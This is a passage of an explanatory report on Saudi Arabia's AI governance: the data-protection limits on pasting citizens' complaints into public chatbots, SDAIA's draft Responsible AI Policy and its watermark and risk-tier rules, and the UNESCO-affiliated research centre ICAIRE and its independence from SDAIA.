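Suppose a municipal official has 300 complaints about late building permits. They contain names, national ID numbers and, in some cases, medical details that people gave to explain why their permit was urgent. Reading them at two minutes each would take ten hours, so the official wants a free public chatbot to sort them by cause and write a one-page summary.

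The official should first check how the municipality has classified the file. If the data is restricted, the official can't enter it into the public chatbot. If it isn't, the PDPL still applies because the file contains personal data. The citizens gave their details to get a permit, and pasting those details into the chatbot would give them to an outside company, perhaps in another country. Walker notes that the PDPL allows transfers abroad only under certain conditions.

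The official could remove the personal details, since a summary of causes doesn't need them. Deleting names and ID numbers may not be enough, because a complaint from "a wheelchair user in the last house on the road" still identifies someone. If the municipality hosts its own tool, or has one whose supplier has agreed not to train on its data, the official could use that instead. If neither exists and the complaints are hard to anonymise, the official should read them without using AI.

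The official shouldn't make this choice alone. The data office oversees the legal and ethical questions, so it should decide whether the file may go into a tool, which tool, and what the official must remove first. The official would still be best placed to check the result, because they have the complaints at hand.

That check would catch some mistakes. Suppose the official compares 30 randomly chosen complaints with the categories the tool gave them. If the tool misfiled 30 of the 300, the official has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If it misfiled only three, the chance falls to about 27%. A sample is therefore enough to judge whether the tool is generally reliable, but someone has to read all 300 complaints to be sure of finding a single one about a dangerous building that the tool filed under "paperwork".

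A data leak is much harder to notice. The summary could be perfect even though the provider now holds 300 people's details. SDAIA warns that it is difficult to establish whether a model has leaked sensitive information. The municipality might learn of the mistake from its network logs, a colleague or a citizen's complaint, or it might never find out. The official's best course is to report the mistake to the data office at once, record what was in the chat history and then delete it.

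### What the draft Responsible AI Policy would require

In April 2026, SDAIA asked for comments on a draft policy that would make much of this advice mandatory. According to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft*, SDAIA wanted to balance innovation with responsible adoption and increase trust in AI. The draft covers government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in Saudi Arabia. Read literally, this includes a student who publishes a homemade chatbot, but Digital Policy Alert reports that mandatory compliance would begin with large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors.

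The table compares SDAIA's advice to the public with the duties that Digital Policy Alert describes in its summaries of the draft.

| Subject | Existing advice | Duty in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Include identifiable watermarks in generative AI systems | Embed tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs and track content |
| Training on personal data | Let users agree or refuse | Get new, explicit consent before using data for training |
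| Bias | Test models and use representative data | Diversify data sources |
| Testing | Set standards for judging reliability | Stress-test systems continuously |
| Responsible staff | Appoint specialists to handle alerts | Appoint protection representatives and a system evaluator, and set up an AI office |
| Training for people | Train staff and raise awareness | Run programmes for developers and employees |

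For ordinary users, the biggest change would be the rule on personal data. The current advice is voluntary, so providers can decide whether to offer users a choice about their data. According to Digital Policy Alert, under the draft a provider that had consent to use someone's data for one purpose would have to ask again before training a model on it. Organisations would also have to host data and models securely, in line with national rules on data sovereignty.

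The watermark rule would be the hardest to apply. SDAIA's document for the public suggests visible marks or hidden codes for images, small changes to the echo for audio, and particular combinations of words or characters for text. One way to mark text is to make the model favor a secret half of its vocabulary. Ordinary writing would take about 50 of every 100 words from that half. If the model took 75, the difference would be five times the standard deviation, the typical variation due to chance, so a detector could identify the watermark reliably. In a ten-word message, the same preference produces a difference of only 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily occur by chance.

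Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. If someone replaced half of the 100 words, the expected count would fall to about 62, or 2.5 standard deviations above chance. Some outputs, such as a credit score or a one-word decision, are too short to carry a watermark. SDAIA would need to define "all AI outputs" more narrowly or accept a label beside the output.

The draft would also require developers to build in features that make a model's outputs and decisions understandable to users. This is feasible for a simple scoring model but much harder for a large language model, because researchers still can't reliably trace why such a model gave a particular answer. A provider might satisfy the rule with an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't describe what the model did.

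Organisations would have to protect data at every stage, from collection to archiving, and have a way to report incidents. Government bodies would also have to notify SDAIA immediately of serious incidents and shut systems down as far as necessary to limit further harm, according to Digital Policy Alert. The municipality could then no longer leave a serious leak from its own AI system to its data office alone.

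Under the internal governance rules, protection representatives would monitor systems and apply safeguards, an evaluator would carry out periodic reviews, and an AI office would check compliance and report to SDAIA. Digital Policy Alert adds that organisations would have to document each system's whole lifecycle, record incidents and protect children from harm. A bank could probably assign most of this work to existing compliance staff, but a company with five employees could not unless SDAIA allowed one person to hold several roles.

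Private organisations that develop, operate or deploy AI products would also have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificate every year. SDAIA would run a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for testing and certifying systems. But some existing advice may stay voluntary. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) doesn't list copyright among the requirements, so developers may not have a new duty to license their training data.

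### Whether every system would have the same duties

*Saudi Arabia's Draft Responsible AI Policy Closes Consultation on 3 May* (AI in Arabia, 2026) claims that Saudi Arabia chose universal design rules instead of the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. On this account, every developer would have the same obligations, whatever their system does.

The draft policy's design duties on watermarks, content tracking, bias and interpretability seem to apply to all developers. Digital Policy Alert's summary of them makes no exception for low-risk systems. But Digital Policy Alert also describes four risk tiers: critical, high, limited, and minimal or negligible. Developers could not release critical-risk systems and would need SDAIA's accreditation before releasing high-risk ones. Access Partnership also found four levels in the draft, along with audits for high-risk systems.

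Under the draft policy, the developers of a spam filter and of a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first would both have to follow the design rules. If SDAIA put the filter in the lowest tier and the hospital system in the high tier, only the hospital system would need SDAIA's approval before release. The draft therefore combines duties for all systems with extra ones for riskier systems, and it resembles the European law more than AI in Arabia suggests.

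### Legal status and penalties

SDAIA does not appear to have adopted the policy as of early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of the consultation on 3 May. On 8 September the OECD added an entry, *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), that classes the policy as binding but "proposed or under development", meaning that it is intended to become binding. The entry also lists early outcomes, including greater awareness of AI governance, but these cannot yet have come from compliance with an adopted policy. According to the entry, further regulations and standards are expected to make the policy more enforceable, so adoption alone might not settle what companies have to do.

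The draft's penalties are vague. SDAIA could suspend critical or high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that do not comply, but Digital Policy Alert lists no fines. Suspension could cost a large provider more than a fine would, but the maker of a limited-risk chatbot that lacks watermarks would not face it.

AI in Arabia expects SDAIA to enforce the policy through the system it already uses for the PDPL. That would work where the policy and the PDPL overlap, as with unlawful training on personal data, but a missing watermark does not breach the PDPL. SDAIA would need a separate legal basis to fine a company for a missing watermark, and the published summaries of the draft don't include one.

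## What ICAIRE does and how to judge its work

SDAIA wrote its guidelines and draft policy for people and organisations in Saudi Arabia. ICAIRE also works with other countries, and its purpose is to promote AI ethics in line with a standard that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021.

### The UNESCO standard

That standard is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which its General Conference adopted in Paris. In the preamble, the member states recognise that AI affects societies deeply, for good and ill, partly because it influences how people think, interact and make decisions. They then agree on four values and ten principles, including fairness, privacy and human oversight, and on policies for fields such as education and health.

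The Recommendation is not a treaty, so it does not legally bind governments. But parts of it are quite specific. It rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles contain nearly the same ban.

All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation together, although Saudi Gazette counts Saudi Arabia among the pioneers in adopting it. What each country did next therefore matters more. UNESCO helps countries assess this with its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which covers their laws, institutions and skills. ICAIRE's acting head told Al-Eqtisadiah that Saudi Arabia has submitted a report it prepared with UNESCO.

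### What Category 2 status means

ICAIRE is a Category 2 center, which means that it works under UNESCO's auspices but is legally outside the organisation, unlike Category 1 institutes, which are part of it. UNESCO's strategy for Category 2 centers (2016) gives them legal and functional autonomy and accepts no liability for them, "be it managerial, financial or otherwise". UNESCO would therefore not be liable if ICAIRE ran out of money or published a poor study.

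The host government usually pays for a Category 2 center. UNESCO may lend experts or exchange staff, and it lets the center use UNESCO's name and contacts. The governing board normally includes representatives of the host government and UNESCO's director-general. In many centers, the board's chair appoints the director after consulting UNESCO.

The terms depend on each center's agreement with UNESCO. UNESCO has a model agreement that sets out both sides' rights and obligations, and its staff must explain any departure from it in a feasibility study before the center is approved. Some of these rules may have changed, because UNESCO's Executive Board considered a new management framework, *Instituts et centres de catégorie 2* (2019), before Saudi Arabia founded ICAIRE.

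The feasibility study also has to cover the center's finances and any overlap with existing centers. Overlap was an issue for ICAIRE because the International Research Centre on AI (IRCAI) in Slovenia already had Category 2 status. ICAIRE's emphasis on Arab countries, which Saudi Gazette reported when UNESCO approved the center, gives it a more distinct role.

### From Cabinet approval to a statute

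Saudi Arabia and UNESCO took three years to complete the center's legal basis.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | The Saudi Cabinet approves ICAIRE and grants it legal personality and financial and administrative independence |
| 16 November 2023 | UNESCO's General Conference grants it Category 2 status |
| September 2024 | Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE sign an agreement on the center's work |
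| 4 August 2026 | The Cabinet approves ICAIRE's statute |

Economy Middle East gives the date of the General Conference's decision. Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* describes the agreement, which commits ICAIRE to supporting research, raising awareness of AI ethics, coordinating policy and building skills. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center* (2026) covers the statute.

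The Cabinet had already granted ICAIRE legal, financial and administrative independence in 2023, so the statute changed less than some of the coverage suggests. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* reports that the statute gave the center this independence, but also calls the approval "a procedural step" that finalises it, which seems more accurate.

The more useful change is probably to the center's governance. Akhbaar24, a Saudi news site, reports that under the statute a board of directors supervises ICAIRE, makes its plans and internal rules, and monitors its finances. So outsiders know which body to hold responsible if the center spends badly or achieves little. But a board can make ICAIRE independent of SDAIA only if its members are willing to disagree with SDAIA.

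### Who runs the center

Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of SDAIA, chairs ICAIRE's board. He signed the 2024 agreement for the Saudi government, and Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, signed for UNESCO. ICAIRE was the third party to the agreement, so Alghamdi represented one party while chairing the board of another.

ICAIRE's managers have also had close ties to SDAIA. Abdulrahman Habib was SDAIA's deputy research director and led the development of the AI Ethics Principles before he took charge of ICAIRE, according to his OECD profile, *Abdulrahman Habib*. By September 2026 he was speaking as SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, and Majed Alshehri was ICAIRE's acting director-general.

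ICAIRE and SDAIA have good reasons to share people. Few specialists know both the technology and the diplomacy around it, and Habib had experience of both. He had been an assistant professor at the University of North Texas and had represented Saudi Arabia on AI ethics at UNESCO and the OECD. But sharing people is a problem when ICAIRE has to assess SDAIA's work. If ICAIRE had reviewed the AI Ethics Principles while Habib was its director, he would have been reviewing his own project.

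Saudi Arabia's own description of the center is ambiguous about its independence from SDAIA. The country's national contact point added ICAIRE to the OECD's database of AI policies in August 2025. The entry, *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), describes the center as financially and administratively independent but lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation. Economy Middle East calls ICAIRE one of SDAIA's most notable efforts to advance AI ethics.

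These descriptions can all be true, because the government can have a great deal of influence over a legally independent center. A center with its own legal personality can sign contracts, hire staff and keep its own accounts, but it may still depend on the government for money and on SDAIA's president for approval of its plans.

### Arab states, training and research

Much of ICAIRE's announced work consists of convening people. Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Discusses Ethical Use of AI with Arab Countries* describes a series of meetings, some online, with specialists and academics from Oman, Bahrain, Egypt, Morocco, Jordan, Libya and Palestine. UNESCO, the Arab League and the Gulf Cooperation Council also sent representatives. ICAIRE called for clear standards and practical measures to apply AI ethics, and urged the relevant authorities to adopt them.

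Its work on the readiness methodology could be more useful. Alshehri told Al-Eqtisadiah that UNESCO would launch a second version, RAM 2.0, at the Riyadh forum in September 2026, and that ICAIRE would help translate it into Arabic and make it easier for member states to use. An official in Libya or Jordan could then work through the assessment in Arabic. But simplifying it could remove the questions that governments find hardest to answer, such as who checks the police's use of AI, and these may also be the most important. Readers of both languages can compare the Arabic version with UNESCO's original to check that no such question is missing.

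Middle East AI News lists two further priorities: the Elevate program, which teaches AI skills to women around the world, and helping Arabic-speaking countries in North Africa develop AI in Arabic. Alshehri cited a rough estimate that women make up only 25% of people in the technology industry worldwide, and described empowering them as one of ICAIRE's main roles.

The article does not give the number of women who have completed Elevate. It reports that ICAIRE designed its activities to contribute to eight of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals and seven of UNESCO's nine programme outcomes. Those figures describe ICAIRE's plans and don't measure its results.

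ICAIRE also called for responsible and inclusive use of AI at a UNESCO science conference in July 2026, according to Arab News' *Experts urge responsible use of AI at major Paris conference* (2026). A month earlier, UNESCO, IRCAI and ICAIRE had invited researchers to propose papers and panels for a workshop at the Riyadh forum, as IRCAI announced in *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026).

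### The Riyadh forum of September 2026

The fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI met in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. SDAIA organised it in partnership with UNESCO and ICAIRE. UNESCO has held the forum since 2022. The formal opening was on the second day, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

Xinhua's Arabic service reported 1,200 attendees, with more than 100 speakers in over 30 sessions and workshops. It published these figures as the forum opened, so they may be expected rather than final. More than 60 ministers and international representatives came, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026).

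The main agreed outcome was a joint statement that Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE issued after a closed ministerial meeting on 15 September. The participants wanted countries to keep building on the 2021 Recommendation and UNESCO to give member states more help with national AI strategies. They also asked for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and for cooperation that includes companies, universities and civil society. These points come from allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), which mentions no deadline, budget or target.

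The statement carries three names, but the meeting had only two chairs: Alghamdi, who represented Saudi Arabia and was also ICAIRE's chairman, and Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general. ICAIRE's name therefore adds little evidence of wider support. The statement also should not count as a promise by 60 governments unless they endorsed the text themselves.

UNESCO could show whether the Riyadh meeting achieved anything by publishing a follow-up list of the countries that asked for help with a strategy, the help they received and the policies they changed. If three African governments had used the Arabic version of RAM 2.0 by the next forum, that would be better evidence of the meeting's success than its attendance of 1,200.

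### How to test ICAIRE's results

Readers can judge ICAIRE's research by looking for published studies that its staff wrote or that it funded, with enough detail for others to repeat the work. Hosting a workshop is useful, but credit for the papers belongs to the researchers who present them.

ICAIRE is interested in Arabic-language AI, and how well chatbots handle dialects would be a good subject for it to study. Suppose it asked a chatbot 500 questions about public services in standard Arabic and the same 500 in Moroccan Arabic, and the chatbot answered 5% wrongly in standard Arabic and 20% wrongly in Moroccan Arabic. Moroccans who write as they speak would get four times as many wrong answers. Publishing the questions and scoring rules would be more useful than a general call for inclusive AI, because a Moroccan university could repeat the test and a ministry could demand a better product.

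The best evidence of ICAIRE's independence would be a published disagreement with SDAIA. For example, ICAIRE could propose a narrower watermark rule for the draft Responsible AI Policy.

In September 2026 the two bodies expressed very similar views. Alshehri told Al-Eqtisadiah that rapid progress in AI was not a concern in itself and that the challenge was to make ethics and regulation keep pace, not to slow AI down. Alghamdi had expressed the same view a day earlier. One shared opinion is weak evidence, since many people outside Saudi Arabia hold it too. Stronger evidence would be ICAIRE going several years without criticising any SDAIA policy, since many of those policies fall within its field.

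**Use by other states.** The seven countries at ICAIRE's meetings are a third of the Arab League's 21 members besides Saudi Arabia, which is a fair start for a young center. But the specialists and academics who attended may have had no power to change policy at home. Stronger evidence would be another country's health ministry using ICAIRE's advice to rewrite its rules for buying AI, or a regulator citing an ICAIRE study when it rejected a system. It would also help to know whether a country chose the advice on its merits or received it with Saudi funding.

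UNESCO periodically reviews Category 2 centers, and its requirements are a useful guide to what outsiders should ask for. UNESCO says a center must give the review team its annual progress reports, a self-assessment every two years, independent audits, board minutes, and lists of its staff, key publications, donors and partners. The center must also account for its support to member states.

Readers would learn the most about SDAIA's influence from the board's minutes and the list of donors, which would show who funds ICAIRE and whether any board member has ever opposed Alghamdi. ICAIRE could publish both now, without waiting for UNESCO's main review, which normally takes place before UNESCO decides whether to renew a center's agreement. These agreements usually last at least six years, so the decision on ICAIRE may not come until about 2030.

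Even a favorable review would leave questions open, because UNESCO mainly checks whether a center contributes to UNESCO's own programme, and ICAIRE could do that well while avoiding any criticism of the Saudi government. UNESCO also has a stake in the relationship, since Saudi Arabia hosts its forum and supports a center that carries out its work.

### Soft power and human rights

Middle East AI News calls ICAIRE a "soft power play", an attempt to gain influence through reputation and ideas rather than force or money. On this reading, Saudi Arabia wants to help shape international AI rules and raise its standing abroad.

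Officials have given this view some support. Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, the culture minister, said that hosting the forum reflected the Kingdom's advanced position on the international stage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*. Hassan (2026), in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*, reported that ICAIRE made almost the same point a few days later. A minister can be expected to promote his country, but this is an odd role for an international research center.

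ICAIRE's work can be useful even though Saudi Arabia seeks prestige from it. The center's stated aims are to support research, teach skills and help developing countries, and Saudi Arabia would gain more prestige from a center that did these things well than from one that only held conferences. An Arabic assessment tool is just as useful to Jordan whatever Saudi Arabia's motives for funding it. Seeking prestige conflicts with doing useful work only when good research would embarrass the government.

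Human rights groups have good reason to watch for that conflict. Duaa Dhainy said she feared the state would use AI against human rights defenders. She was not talking about ICAIRE, but her concern applies to any Saudi body that promotes ethical AI abroad while activists at home risk punishment.

A week before the forum, UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Anany, praised the partnership and welcomed Saudi efforts to advance ethical AI, according to Ajel News' *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* (2026). His praise for the host did not answer the human rights concern. UNESCO could argue that working with Saudi Arabia gives critics a standard to hold the government to, because the Recommendation rules out mass surveillance. That argument would be much more convincing if ICAIRE applied the standard to a Saudi case, such as the Riyadh municipality's AI cameras,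 and published its findings.
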